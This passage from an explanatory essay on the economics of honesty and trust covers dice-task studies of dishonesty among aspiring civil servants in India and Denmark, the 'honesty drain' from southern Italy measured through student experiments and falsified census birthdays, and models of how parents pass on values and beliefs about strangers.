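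Being grouped with cooperative people had a more lasting effect. In the last round, the typical member of Gächter and Thöni's most cooperative groups still contributed all 20 units, although some members contributed less. Members could not be punished, and there were no later rounds in which they could benefit from having cooperated. Among the random groups, those that had cooperated most were no longer significantly different from the rest by the end.

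In a combined analysis of 241 groups from nine papers, Guido and colleagues found that cooperation did not decline over time when participants chose their groups and had rules to support them, but did decline when experimenters sorted people into groups. Cooperation held up better in Gächter and Thöni's best groups and Rigdon and colleagues' sorted pairs than in the average experimenter-sorted group. In both studies, the experimenters sorted people by how they had behaved when they had no reason to pretend, which may be hard to repeat once people know that their choices decide which group they join.

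## Who applies for government jobs in India and Denmark

The people in these experiments chose partners or groups for an hour or two, but choosing an occupation can sort people for decades. This may matter most in government, where officials control public money and permits. If dishonest graduates are keener than honest ones to become officials, a civil service will be less honest than the population it recruits from, even if the job changes nobody's character. Several groups of economists and political scientists have studied this by giving students a chance to cheat and asking what jobs they want.

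### Detecting cheats without catching them

People who cheat may also lie about it in a survey. Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi avoided this problem by having people roll a die in private and paying them according to the number they reported. Nobody can prove that any one report is false, but if far more than a sixth of a group report the best-paid number, some of them must be lying.

If each person rolls a die only once, researchers can estimate how much a group cheats but can't identify the likely cheats. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2013) therefore had each person roll 42 times and paid half a rupee per reported point. Honest people average 147 points, and only about one in a hundred gets more than 173. Someone who reports 190 has almost certainly cheated, though researchers can't tell on which rolls.

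Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2015), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, used a version that works online. A student thinks of a number from one to six, watches a die roll on the screen, and only then reports the number he had in mind. A correct guess earns him an extra 2 Danish kroner, about 33 US cents. Over 40 rounds, an honest student guesses correctly 6.7 times on average. A student who lies whenever it pays in a fraction θ of rounds wins with probability 1/6 + (5/6)θ, so his cheat rate can be estimated as

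θ = 6/5 × (correct guesses/40 − 1/6).

A student with twenty correct guesses has an estimated cheat rate of 40 percent. Luck makes the estimate for one student imprecise, but it largely averages out when researchers compare groups.

Cheating for a few coins in a game may indicate how a person behaves elsewhere. In *Behavioral Dishonesty in the Public Sector*, Olsen, Hjorth and colleagues cite studies in which people who cheated more in such games also misbehaved more at school or broke more prison rules. Hanna and Wang tested whether the dice task also predicts misconduct by officials.

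### Indian students and nurses

In 2012 Hanna and Wang recruited 669 final-year students from seven universities in Bangalore and paid them more for reporting higher die rolls. About 34 percent reported totals at or above the level that only one honest person in a hundred would reach. Students whose totals were one standard deviation higher were 4.2 percentage points more likely to want a government job. Students in the top half were 6.3 points more likely to want one than those in the bottom half, though this second result is statistically weaker.

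These differences are small. If half the students wanted government jobs, about 53% of those who did would come from the higher-scoring half, compared with 47% of those who didn't. Students who kept more money for themselves when they could give some to charity were also keener on government jobs. But students who lied to another student for money in a separate game were no more likely to want a government job, so the result depends on how researchers measure dishonesty.

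Hanna and Wang also gave the dice task to 165 government nurses. In an earlier project, inspectors had made surprise visits to the nurses' health centres over two years and recorded who was missing. Nurses who scored above the median were absent about 7 percentage points more often than the others. The nurses' scores were unrelated to the attendance of the doctors they worked with, so the result probably doesn't just reflect badly run health centres. But it is fragile, because the difference is statistically significant only after adjusting for the nurses' backgrounds and the design of the attendance project.

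India selects many of its officials by examination. Hanna and Wang found that abler applicants were neither more corrupt nor more public-spirited than others, so choosing the ablest would leave the average honesty of recruits unchanged. In theory, an exam that picks the ablest applicants could also pick the most corrupt, the most public-spirited, or both. Suppose government pays everyone 30, while private firms pay able graduates 50 and less able ones 25. A less able graduate may apply for the salary alone, but an able one applies only if bribes, or the satisfaction of serving the public, are worth more than 20 to her. Perhaps this pattern did not appear in the data because able people also find the exam easier to prepare for.

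### Danish students

Denmark regularly ranks as the least corrupt country in the world. In December 2014, Barfort and colleagues surveyed 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen. About 60 percent of Danish state administrators have degrees in these or closely related fields.

The Danish students' average cheat rate was 42 percent. Between 17 and 23 percent of them cheated almost always, 14 to 17 percent almost never, and the rest fell in between. A larger share of the Danish students than of the Indian students scored above the honest range, but this doesn't show that Danes are less honest, because people tend to cheat more when they only have to misreport a guess, as in the Danish experiment.

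In Denmark, students who wanted government jobs cheated less, the opposite of the pattern in India. Those who ranked public administration among their top two of eight kinds of job cheated 36 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. The most honest students account for much of the difference. About 53 percent of those who virtually never cheated preferred public administration, compared with about 35 percent of those who cheated at least half the time. Dishonest students were especially drawn to finance. It was the first choice of 19 percent of the more dishonest half and 9 percent of the more honest half.

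Even so, the aspiring officials cheated in more than a third of rounds, so their honesty alone can't explain why Denmark has so little corruption. Danish public employees do have opportunities for corruption, and courts have convicted more than ten of them of taking bribes from the IT company Atea. Barfort and colleagues think monitoring probably helps keep such cases rare.

### How each intake could shape the next

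Barfort and colleagues suggest that Denmark may benefit from a "virtuous cycle". A clean service offers dishonest graduates little to steal and honest graduates good colleagues, so it attracts honest recruits, who keep it clean. A corrupt service would attract dishonest recruits in the same way and stay corrupt. Selection would then amplify itself, with a tipping point like the one for reciprocators and defectors.

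A simple model shows what the cycle requires. Suppose half of all graduates are honest, and each cohort of officials completely replaces the one before. Before deciding whether to apply, each graduate hears about three current officials, chosen at random, and considers the service clean if at least two of them are honest. If a share h of officials is honest, the chance of this is 3h² − 2h³. Honest graduates apply with probability A if they consider the service clean and B if they don't. For dishonest graduates the two probabilities are reversed. The honest share of the next cohort is then

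h′ = [B + (A − B)(3h² − 2h³)] / (A + B).

The table uses A = 0.9 and B = 0.1.

| Honest share of this cohort | Graduates who consider the service clean | Honest share of the next cohort |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 12% |
| 20% | 10% | 18% |
| 30% | 22% | 27% |
| 40% | 35% | 38% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 62% |
| 70% | 78% | 73% |
| 80% | 90% | 82% |
| 90% | 97% | 88% |

These figures form an S-shaped curve when the next cohort's honesty is plotted against this cohort's. The curve crosses the diagonal, where the two cohorts are equally honest, at 15, 50 and 85 percent. The crossings at 15 and 85 percent are stable, and the one at 50 percent is the tipping point. Two countries with identical graduates can therefore end up with very different officials. A service that starts at 60 percent honest passes 80 percent after nine cohorts, while one that starts at 40 percent falls below 20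 percent in the same time.

Suppose a government tries to reduce corruption in a service of 1,000 people, 146 of whom are honest. If it dismisses 600 of the dishonest officials, 37 percent of those who remain are honest, and the service gradually becomes as corrupt as before. It would have to dismiss more than 708 to pass the tipping point. If it could replace dishonest officials with honest ones, 355 replacements would be enough.

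### Is the selection strong enough?

The two stable points exist only if graduates respond strongly to what they hear about the service, which in this model means A must be more than five times B. Below that ratio, the curve crosses the diagonal only once, at 50 percent, and neither a clean service nor a corrupt one lasts.

The Danish figures suggest a much weaker response. Nearly everyone presumably considers the Danish service clean, so the application rates of honest and dishonest graduates there should be close to A and B. Judging by the students' preferences, A is only about 1.5 times B (53 percent against 35). With that ratio, a 90 percent honest service would recruit a cohort that was 59 percent honest, and the next cohort would be 53 percent honest, so a purge of dishonest officials would have little lasting effect.

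If all graduates knew whether most officials were honest, the loop would produce two stable points even with the Danish ratio, at 60 and 40 percent honest officials. That is the largest difference that selection of this strength can produce in this model. Selection could have a larger effect if honest officials also hired and promoted one another, or if corruption in government made the whole population less honest.

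### Other countries

In 2017 Olsen and colleagues, who also ran the Danish study, surveyed male students in ten countries through the polling company YouGov. They analysed the 1,091 who said they would prefer a public-sector job. In five countries with little corruption, these students had an average cheat rate of 43 percent. In five with much more corruption, it was 73 percent. The rates ranged from 26 percent in Britain to 81 percent in Egypt.

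The loop would produce this result, but so would a general difference in honesty between the countries, as Olsen and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't compare aspiring officials with other students, so their results can't show what kind of person is drawn to government.

In the Danish study, students who favoured public administration cheated about 6 percentage points less than the average student. If selection in corrupt countries were equally strong in the opposite direction, aspiring officials there would cheat about 12 points more than those in clean countries, even if students in general were equally honest. The actual difference was 30 points, so most of it probably has causes other than selection. This comparison is rough because the two surveys used different samples and numbers of rounds.

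Singapore does not fit the loop well. It is one of the least corrupt countries in the survey, yet its aspiring officials cheated 64 percent of the time, slightly more than those in Algeria. Supervision or careful hiring may keep corruption low even though applicants cheat. It is also unclear how much honesty differs between countries. *Cut From the Same Cloth* reports a die-rolling experiment with students and coffee-shop customers in five countries. Dishonesty was limited and similar in all five, although other people had predicted that it would vary.

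Researchers in two other corrupt countries tested this more directly by comparing people who wanted government jobs with people who didn't. *Subject pool effects in a corruption experiment* (Alatas, Cameron and colleagues, 2008) found no evidence of selection in Indonesia. Hanna and Wang report that 60 groups of students played a three-person bribery game, and that those who wanted public-sector jobs were no more or less inclined to bribe. The sample was fairly small, and the game was openly about corruption. Hanna and Wang's Indian students showed no selection in the game where they had to lie to another student, so a dice task in Indonesia might have given a different result.

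Gans-Morse and colleagues reported in 2021 that Russian students who hoped for government jobs cheated less and were less willing to bribe than those who preferred private firms. If corruption in government reliably attracted dishonest people, the Russian results should have resembled those from India.

The loop also depends on people responding to how much corruption they believe there is. *Corruption Perceptions and Revealed Behavior* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants played either judges or citizens who could offer bribes. Citizens who thought corruption was common were no more likely to offer bribes. This is only indirect evidence, since people's beliefs about corruption could still affect where they apply for work.

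### Pay and motivation

Differences in pay could explain why India and Denmark differ, without a feedback loop. Danish graduates in these fields start on about 5,000 kroner a month less in government than in private firms, while many developing countries with widespread corruption pay officials considerably more than private employers do. If dishonest people care more about money, they will tend to choose whichever sector pays better.

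The Danish data support this. Students who considered pay one of the two most important features of a job cheated 8 percentage points more than others and were 20 percentage points less likely to favour public administration. Students who gave more to charity cheated less and were more likely to favour public administration. The difference in cheating between those who favoured public administration and those who didn't was 30 percent smaller when comparing students with similar donations and attitudes to pay. Willingness to take risks and ability explained none of the difference.

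Barfort and colleagues also asked the students to choose between their preferred public and private jobs at nine different pay gaps. When the private job paid 20,000 kroner a month more, those who chose the public job cheated 31 percent of the time and those who chose the private one 43 percent. The difference shrank by about 0.4 percentage points for every 1,000 kroner that public pay rose. When the public job paid at least 10,000 kroner more than the private one, those who chose it cheated more. Few students chose the worse-paid job at the largest gaps, so the estimates there are imprecise.

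Higher public pay would therefore probably attract more dishonest applicants in Denmark. Corrupt countries may still have reason not to cut officials' salaries. Barfort and colleagues point out that a well-paid official has more to lose if caught, and that a badly paid one may need bribes to live on. In an experiment by Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, cited by Hanna and Wang, higher wages also attracted applicants with higher IQs, and applicants' self-reported public spirit didn't fall.

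If pay is the main cause, the pattern should change soon after relative pay changes, whereas if the loop is the main cause, a corrupt service should keep attracting dishonest people even after a pay reform. None of these surveys can show which is the main cause, because each collected data from students only once. Barfort and colleagues also note that they had no way to vary students' beliefs about how corrupt the service was.

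### From applicants to officials

Students who say they want a government job may not apply for one or be hired. Barfort and colleagues were able to check the jobs of 155 of their students who had graduated and were working by January 2017. Those who had favoured public administration were 48 percentage points more likely than the others to work in it. Graduates working in public administration had cheated about 9 points less in the survey than the other graduates, much as the stated preferences predicted, but with so few people this difference could easily be due to chance.

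Screening could weaken or reverse the effect of who applies. Hanna and Wang suggest that governments consider more than ability when they recruit, but warn that applicants can manipulate obvious tests of honesty. The dice task would presumably also stop working once applicants knew that a high score could keep them from being hired.

Selection also continues after hiring. Among the Indian nurses, those with more years in government cheated more, but those who had stayed longer at the same health centre cheated less. Hanna and Wang suggest that dishonest nurses may be better at getting transferred to desirable posts, or that health centres may keep honest nurses longer. The job may also change people. Indonesian public servants tolerated corruption less than students did. Alatas and colleagues attribute this to experience, because the public servants more often mentioned the harm corruption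 does to society.

A field experiment in 40 countries directly compared the honesty of people already working in public and private jobs. Researchers handed supposedly lost wallets to reception staff and recorded who contacted the owner. Public and private employees did so equally often, so any selection among applicants had not made the public employees at these desks noticeably more or less honest than the private ones.

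## Who leaves southern Italy

Emigration sorts people between places, much as career choice sorts them between employers. In the European University Institute's *Mapping honesty and migration*, the economist Andrea Ichino recalls a doctoral student who had left Calabria, in the far south of Italy, because staying would have meant accepting behaviour she considered unethical. If honest people leave a place at a higher rate than others, it becomes less honest even if nobody who stays behind changes. This is called an honesty drain. Ichino has worked on two studies of whether it happens in Italy, one with high-school students and one with census records.

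### A die roll with the school's money

In 2015, Casari, Ichino and colleagues (*Civicness drain*, 2018) tested 671 final-year students in 33 classes in the Calabrian province of Cosenza. A year later they tested 394 students in 23 classes in Emilia-Romagna, a northern region. Each student rolled a die behind a partition and reported the number. A six earned €10 in petrol vouchers, and any other number earned nothing. Whatever remained of a fixed budget bought the school copier paper, which Italian schools often lack. A student who falsely reported a six therefore took money from the school, much as a tax evader takes it from the public.

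In Emilia-Romagna, 71 percent of students reported a number other than six, compared with 49 percent in Calabria. Casari and colleagues count these students as honest because they gave up €10 they could have had by lying. A student who reported a six may have lied or really rolled one. For every five honest students who roll another number, about one rolls a six. By that ratio, about 59 percent of students in Calabria were honest, and roughly a fifth of the sixes reported there came from honest students, compared with about half in Emilia-Romagna.

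Honesty also varied widely within Calabria. The share of students who reported another number ranged from 6 to 82 percent across its classes, compared with 52 to 93 percent in Emilia-Romagna.

### Which students moved north

The researchers traced 648 of the Calabrian students in the autumn after they graduated. About a third had moved to the North, nearly all of them to study, although Calabria has three universities. According to national statistics, such moves are usually long-term. Students who had reported a six were about as likely to move as the others, so Calabria as a whole did not lose honest students at a higher rate than dishonest ones.

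The pattern differed between classes. The table shows the probabilities of leaving that Casari and colleagues estimated after adjusting for family income, ability and other characteristics. The last column shows how the mix would change if students left at these rates.

| Share of class reporting another number | Of these, share who move north | Of those reporting a six, share who move north | Share reporting another number among those who stay |
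|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | 25% | 16% |
| 30% | 34% | 32% | 29% |
| 40% | 30% | 36% | 42% |
| 50% | 29% | 36% | 53% |
| 60% | 32% | 33% | 60% |
| 70% | 38% | 27% | 66% |
| 80% | 49% | 18% | 71% |

Honest students left at a higher rate than students who reported a six where honesty was rare or very common, and at a lower rate in between. Taken literally, these figures imply a tipping point where about one third of people are honest and a stable mix where about 60 percent are. Departures make a place more dishonest if it starts below the tipping point, and move it towards the stable mix if it starts anywhere above. Traders who could check each other's character produced a similar pattern.

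The evidence for the two ends of the table is weak. About nine in ten classes fell between 30 and 75 percent, so the largest differences are based on very few classes. A simpler, unadjusted comparison of three equal groups of classes shows the same pattern but much smaller differences. In the least honest third, honest students had 16 percent higher odds of moving than students who reported a six. Their odds were 30 percent lower in the middle third and 17 percent higher in the most honest third.

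The table probably overstates the drain from very honest classes. If 80 percent of a class report a number other than six, the researchers' method implies that about four in five of the reported sixes are genuine rolls by honest students. Those students should move about as often as other honest students, so at least 39 percent of the students who reported a six should leave, but the estimate is only 18 percent.

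*Civicness Drain* (Michaeli, Casari and colleagues, 2023), the version published in *The Economic Journal*, also reports a drain only where local honesty is low or high. The researchers do not claim that a class's honesty caused its members to leave or stay, because classes differ in many other ways.

### Enforcement, acceptance and risk

Casari and colleagues built a model to explain the pattern. It has two regions, and everyone owes one unit of tax. Honest people always pay. Dishonest people pay only if the expected fine for evading is larger than the tax. The authorities can pursue only a limited number of evaders, so evading becomes safer as more people do it.

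Suppose the fine is three times the tax and the authorities can catch a tenth of the population. If 15 percent of people are dishonest, as in Emilia-Romagna, and all of them evade, each has a two-in-three chance of being caught. The expected fine is then twice the tax, so they do better by paying, and everyone pays. If 41 percent are dishonest, as in Calabria, and all of them evade, the chance of being caught is about 24 percent and the expected fine is 0.73 times the tax, so they do better by evading. If enough of them started paying at once to bring evaders below 30 percent of the population, the expected fine would exceed the tax and the rest would pay too. The model assumes that this doesn't happen.

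In the South only dishonest people benefit from tax evasion, while in the North everyone pays their taxes, whatever their character. Honest people therefore have more to gain by moving north. If nothing else mattered, they would leave every southern town at a higher rate than dishonest people.

But migrants can't be sure that northerners will trust them enough to hire them or rent to them. In the model, southerners judge their chances by how honest their home town is. To support this assumption, the researchers asked Calabrian students whether someone from the northern city of Forlì would expect a lost wallet to be returned more often in Forlì or in Cosenza. Students from more honest classes were more optimistic about northern opinion, though only 234 answered and the link is statistically weak.

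In a very dishonest town, honest people pay for everyone else, so they leave for the North even though they expect a cool welcome there. Dishonest people stay because they have little hope of being accepted elsewhere, even though the town has few honest people to exploit. In a very honest town, honest people leave because they expect a good welcome and better public services in the North, while dishonest people stay because they have many people to exploit. In towns between these extremes, moving is risky, so cautious honest people stay and dishonest people who like risk leave.

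This last step requires dishonest people to be more willing to take risks, and the data support it. Of the students who reported a six, 48 percent rated their willingness to take risks at 8 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 39 percent of the others. The dip in departures from middling classes was also deepest among the most cautious honest students, as the model predicts.

However, the researchers designed the model to fit a pattern they had already found. In the first version of the study, Casari and colleagues explained the same pattern by assuming instead that the authorities give up enforcement altogether in a dishonest region. A better test would be to look for the pattern among students in another region with high emigration.

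### False birthdays in the census

Researchers can test only today's students, but a drain might have begun generations ago. *Rule breaking, honesty and migration* (Anelli, Colussi and Ichino, 2023) measures honesty in the past by looking for false birth dates. Italian parents often registered children born in late December as born in early January. This made the child one of the oldest in the class instead of one of the youngest, delayed a boy's military service by a year, and gave a girl more time to find a husband. A false declaration was a crime punishable by three to ten years in prison.

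In their working paper, Anelli, Colussi and Ichino (2021), in *Aversion to Breaking Rules and Migration*, compare J, the number of registered births from 1 to 5 January, with D, the number from 27 to 31 December. Without cheating the two should be about equal. The share of December births that parents moved to January is therefore

(J − D) / (J + D).

If 100 children have registered birthdays in these ten days, about 50 of the birthdays should be in December and 50 in January. If 15 are in December and 85 in January, parents have registered 35 of the 50 December births, or 70 percent, as January births.

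Old birth registers show the same surge in January births as the 1991 census, so it doesn't come from higher death rates among children born in December. False birthdays quickly became less common after 1954, when doctors and midwives became responsible for registering births. They were more common in places with more absenteeism, property tax evasion and cheating in school exams.

Among people born between 1921 and 1954 who still lived in their part of the country in 1991, the share was about 71 percent in the South and 25 percent in the North. The South here means the former Kingdom of the Two Sicilies, which lasted until 1861. False birthdays were much rarer just north of its old border.

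These shares don't measure honesty alone, since parents may cheat more in towns where officials check less or a January birthday is worth more. Anelli and colleagues therefore compared migrants with stayers born in the same local area and two-year period, whose parents faced similar officials and temptations. For example, among people born in one Calabrian district in 1931 or 1932, they would compare those who lived in the North by 1991 with those who were still in the South. They could do this for 294 of the South's 327 areas.

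Southern migrants were 1.3 percentage points less likely than stayers to have a false birthday, or 1.5 points after adjusting for sex, education and year of birth. In the 17 northern areas with enough people moving south, those who moved were 6 to 10 points more likely than stayers to have a false birthday. Some may have belonged to southern families returning home.

The parents who lied were not always the people who moved, so the study's conclusion depends on the assumption that honesty runs in families. Cheating may also have affected who left. Anelli and colleagues note that children who start school later tend to do better, which may reduce their need to look for work elsewhere. Part of the gap could therefore come from the later school start that a false birthday allowed, rather than from a difference in honesty.

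Another test in the 2021 working paper uses reforms from 1926, when the Fascist government tightened control of local administration and introduced a register of newborn deaths and a midwife service. False birthdays became less common, especially in the South, and returned to their earlier level around 1940. The decline was smaller among families whose children later moved north. Anelli and colleagues take this as evidence that these families were more honest, reasoning that honest people behave the same way whether or not anyone is watching. But the decline would also be smaller if these families had falsified fewer birthdays to begin with.

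### How much honesty southern towns lost

Anelli and colleagues calculated the drain by taking the share of false birthdays among people who stayed in an area and subtracting the share among everyone born there. The result depends on how many people left and how much they differed from those who stayed. With 29 percent leaving and a gap of 1.5 percentage points, it should be about 0.29 × 1.5, or 0.4 points. The measured average was 0.3 points, so emigration made the South very slightly less honest.

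This also explains why the student study could miss such a drain. A gap of 1.5 points means the odds of leaving were about 7 percent higher for honest families. In a sample of 648 students, chance variation can easily hide a difference that small.

The change in honesty varied between areas around the average. A tenth of areas lost more than 1.9 points, and about 45 percent gained some. Many of these changes may be due to chance, however, because the ten-day window contains only about 1,100 births per area. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.3 points even if every area had lost the same amount. The actual standard deviation was 1.7 points.

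Areas with a larger drain have done worse since. An additional drain of 1.7 points was associated with 2.6 percent lower school maths scores and 2.5 percent lower output per worker. Annual growth in labour earnings was 0.2 percentage points lower, compared with an average of 1.8 percent. In the 2016 constitutional referendum, officials in these areas counted votes 4.5 percent more slowly. Anelli and colleagues suggest that counters who trust each other can divide up the ballots instead of checking every one together. These figures control for geography, earlier employment, initial cheating and the loss of educated people.

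Where a larger share of the stayers had false birthdays, so did a larger share of the local politicians they elected. The central government dismissed more city councils for corruption or serious malfunction in areas where the share among politicians was higher. An area where it was about 11 percentage points higher had roughly two more dismissals between 1990 and 2015, compared with an average of about 37 per area.

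Anelli and colleagues don't claim that the drain caused any of these outcomes, and the size of the link with output suggests that something else was involved. False birthdays were 47 points more common in the South than in the North. If each 1.7 points reduced output per worker by 2.5 percent, the gap in output per worker between the two regions would be about twice as large as it is. Honest families may have been especially quick to leave places that were already declining for other reasons.

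### Trustworthiness across Italy

Going by the false-birthday figures, emigration seems to explain very little of the difference between North and South. The average drain of 0.3 points is less than a hundredth of the 47-point gap. A national experiment on trust, which used a different method, led to a similar conclusion.

For *Was Banfield right?* (2021), Aassve, Conzo and Mattioli had 1,015 Italians play the trust game online in 2017. Each participant could send up to €10 to a stranger without knowing which part of Italy the stranger came from, and the experimenters tripled whatever the participant sent.

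Southerners sent about as much as other Italians but returned about 80 cents less on average, compared with a national average return of €9.44. The gap was larger when they had received more. In a follow-up survey, Aassve and colleagues asked participants where they had lived and where their parents came from, and they conclude that migration from South to North does not explain the gap.

They also found that people with a southern parent returned less, but that this difference was smaller among those living in the North. Living among northerners may have made this group more trustworthy, but the same pattern could arise if the more trustworthy southern families had moved north. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a large role for the drain than against a small one.

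The regional pattern also differs from that in the student study. Southerners returned €1.28 less than people in the North-West, people in central Italy €1.15 less, and people in the North-East €1.06 less. Participants in Sicily and Sardinia returned slightly more. The North-East includes Emilia-Romagna, where students had cheated far less than in Calabria. Honesty about a die roll and generosity towards someone who has trusted you may be partly separate traits, and emigration could affect one without affecting the other.

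### Individualists who left Scandinavia

Emigration can have a larger effect when a trait makes leaving easier. In *Those Who Stayed*, the economist Anne Sofie Beck Knudsen studied the mass emigration from Denmark, Norway and Sweden in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. She used uncommon first names as one sign of individualism, assuming that parents who valued fitting in chose common ones. Children from more individualistic households were more likely to emigrate later, probably because they found it easier to leave their relatives and neighbours.

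The people who stayed were therefore more collectivist, meaning they attached more importance to their group and its customs. Knudsen finds that districts with more emigration became less individualistic and the change lasted. Individualistic districts also sent more emigrants, so emigration made districts more alike. This is the opposite of a trap, in which places that have already lost a trait lose it fastest.

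Knudsen's study doesn't show whether emigration made Scandinavians more or less trustworthy. Collectivists may be loyal to their own group and wary of strangers, but they may also be reliable neighbours. Scandinavian countries are now among the most trusting in the world despite this loss of individualists.

### Unequal departures over several generations

Even a small difference in departure rates adds up if it continues. Suppose a town starts with 60 percent honest people, nobody moves in, children take after their parents, and both types have equally many children. In each generation, the ratio of honest to dishonest people is multiplied by the share of honest people who stay, divided by the share of dishonest people who stay.

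If 40 percent of honest people and 30 percent of dishonest people leave, the ratio of honest to dishonest people falls from 1.5 to 1.5 × 0.6/0.7, or 1.29, so 56 percent of the remaining town is honest. The table shows this town and two others over ten generations. The first town in the table has a gap about as large as the one in the census study. The last has the gap estimated for the classes in which four-fifths of students reported a six.

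| Honest people who leave | Dishonest people who leave | After 1 generation | After 3 | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28.5% | 59% | 58% | 57% | 55% |
| 40% | 30% | 56% | 49% | 41% | 24% |
| 42% | 25% | 54% | 41% | 29% | 10% |

At the census rate, a town would take about ten generations, or more than two centuries, to lose five percentage points. Differences as large as those in the other two rows would greatly change a town's mix within a few generations, but there is little evidence that they have lasted that long across whole towns.

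If both types begin to leave at the same rate, the share of honest people stops falling, but departures alone do not restore it. The share would recover only if honest people had some advantage at home, as they did when traders could easily check each other's character.

In these examples the departure rates never change, so there is no tipping point, but the estimates from Calabria suggest that the rates depend on the mix of honest and dishonest people. If whole towns behaved like the classes in the student study, a town that started with 25 percent honest people would have about 6 percent after five generations, while one that started with 40 percent would have about 52 percent. In a town of 1,000 with 250 honest people, about 120 honest newcomers would be enough to pass the tipping point. Since so few classes were that dishonest, nobody knows whether a real town would respond this way.

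## Trust passed from parents to children

The census study of Italian migrants assumed that honesty runs in families, but families may also pass on expectations. A girl who grows up hearing that strangers cheat may never lend money to one, whether or not the warning is true. Low trust could then last for generations in a town with no more selfish people than other towns. This is the main alternative to explanations based on the mix of cooperative and selfish people.

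In one economic model, parents pass on values to their children, which changes how many people are cooperative. In another, they pass on beliefs about strangers, and the mix of cooperative and selfish people stays the same.

### Parents who instil values

*The Scope of Cooperation* (Tabellini, 2008) models people who meet once and play a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone gets some satisfaction from cooperating, but it fades with the social or geographical distance between the players, more slowly for "good" people than for "bad" ones. Both types therefore cooperate with people close to them, but only good people also cooperate with more distant strangers.

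Suppose defecting gains a player 1 against a cooperator and saves him 2 against a defector, and cooperating with one's nearest neighbour is worth 4 in satisfaction. If this satisfaction fades at a rate of 1 per unit of distance for bad people, they cooperate up to a distance of 1.4. If it fades at a rate of 0.4 for good people, and a share n of the population is good, they cooperate with people further away as long as

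4e^(−0.4 × distance) > 2 − n.

This takes them to a distance of 2.0 if a fifth of the population is good and 3.0 if four fifths are, because they run less risk of being cheated when more people are good.

Parents can make an effort to raise a good child, and they judge the child's life by their own values. Good children earn less than bad ones, so parents who cared only about income would not make this effort. Only good parents make it, and they try harder when good values affect behaviour over a wider range of dealings. Values and behaviour therefore reinforce each other, because good people cooperate more widely when more people are good, and this gives good parents more reason to raise good children.

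If a share δ of children turn out good without any effort, and a good parent's effort adds f to that chance, the good share in the next generation is

n′ = δ + fn.

With δ = 0.2 and f = 0.5, the share of good people settles at 40 percent. Suppose better courts make it safer to deal with strangers, and good parents' effort rises until f is 0.7. The share then climbs to 48, 54 and 58 percent over three generations, and would eventually settle at 67 percent. If the courts then get worse and f returns to 0.5, the gain fades over several generations, with the share falling to 49, 44 and then 42 percent.

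The effect can be permanent if people vote on how strong the courts should be. A population that starts with many good people chooses strong courts, which encourage parents to raise more good children. A population that starts with few good people chooses weak courts, and good people remain few.

However, Tabellini finds that better enforcement among neighbours reduces the share of good people, because bad people then behave well in a wider range of dealings and parents have less reason to instil good values. His example is the Sicilian mafia, which protected dealings within a local circle and made dealings outside it more dangerous.

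Parents might also instil cooperative values for the child's own benefit. In *Why do parents socialize their children to behave pro-socially?*, Adriani and Sonderegger (2009) assume that parents care only about their children's material welfare but know things about society that the children don't.

### Parents who teach caution

In *Social Capital as Good Culture*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2007) wanted to explain how a difference in trust could last for centuries. The political scientist Robert Putnam had traced northern Italy's greater trust to its medieval city-states, which lost their independence more than 500 years ago. Voting can't have preserved the city-states' values, because Italians had no elections for about 400 years afterwards.

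In the model, each person has two chances in life to invest a sum with a stranger. For every 1 invested, an honest partner returns 1.5 and a cheat returns 0.1. At first, nobody knows whether 80 percent of people are honest or only 10 percent. Investing returns 1.22 on average in the first case and 0.24 in the second. In fact 80 percent are honest, but only people who invest find this out.

Let π be the probability that a young woman gives to the honest case. If she invests and most people turn out to be honest, she invests again. Otherwise she keeps her money the second time. Investing is worthwhile for her if

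2 × 1.22π + (0.24 + 1)(1 − π) ≥ 2,

which means π must be at least 63 percent. Her parents count only the first investment, perhaps because they would have to help her if it failed. They want her to invest only if

1.22π + 0.24(1 − π) ≥ 1,

or π is at least 78 percent. Suppose they believe that the honest case has a probability of 70 percent. At that probability she would lose 0.07 on average on the first investment and gain 0.15 on the second. Her parents ignore the second, so they teach her to expect worse of people than they do themselves, and she doesn't invest.

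If everyone starts out believing that half of people would repay an investment, nobody invests, even though four in five actually would repay. Nobody then learns the true share, and parents pass on the same belief forever. This low-trust trap doesn't depend on the mix of people in the population. In a town of 1,000, the government could expel all 200 cheats without changing trust, because nobody would invest and discover the difference.

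Small increases in the return from honest partners don't help either. If they returned 1.65 instead of 1.5, the two thresholds would fall to 52 and 69 percent, still above 50. If they returned more than 1.69, a young person with a belief of 50 percent would invest, but her parents would make sure that her belief was lower. They would encourage her only if the return were at least 2.1.

### How a good period can end the trap

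Suppose a new trade route raises the return from an honest partner to 2.2 for one generation. Everyone invests, learns that most people are honest, and tells their children. When the return falls back to 1.5, the children keep investing because they are certain it pays. The temporary rise in the return has permanently raised trust, even though no one has changed type.

A person who invests once learns only how one partner behaved. An honest partner is eight times as likely in the honest case as in the dishonest one (80 percent against 10), so meeting one multiplies the odds of the honest case by eight. Meeting a cheat divides those odds by 4.5. The table shows what families believe if each generation meets one partner, and whether their children invest once the return is back at 1.5.

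| Partners the family has met, in order | Belief in the honest case | Does the next generation invest? |
|---|---|---|
| cheat | 18% | no |
| honest | 89% | yes |
| honest, cheat | 64% | no |
| honest, honest | 98% | yes |
| honest, honest, cheat | 93% | yes |

After one good generation, about 61 percent of families keep investing permanently. The rest stop, mostly because they met a cheat before they had enough good experience to outweigh it.

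A longer good period gives families more time to gather such experience. In simulations by Guiso and colleagues with slightly different numbers, the return rose from 1.5 to 2 and later fell back. When it stayed high for three generations, 19 percent of families eventually stopped investing. The share fell to 8 percent when the high return lasted five generations, and to 2 percent when it lasted eight. When it lasted ten, about as long as the city-states did, almost everyone ended up trusting. But when the return rose only to 1.6, 36 percent of families stopped investing even though the rise lasted 20 generations. These simulations show only that a medieval experience could have had effects for centuries.

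The trap depends on people learning only from their own large investments. If they could invest tiny amounts, they would soon find out that most people are honest. Guiso and colleagues reply that cheats behave well when little is at stake, and that people rarely make choices such as whom to marry or work for, and are slow to discover when they have chosen badly. People who distrust strangers may also distrust what strangers tell them, which could keep them from learning from others' experience.

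### Do children inherit their parents' trust?

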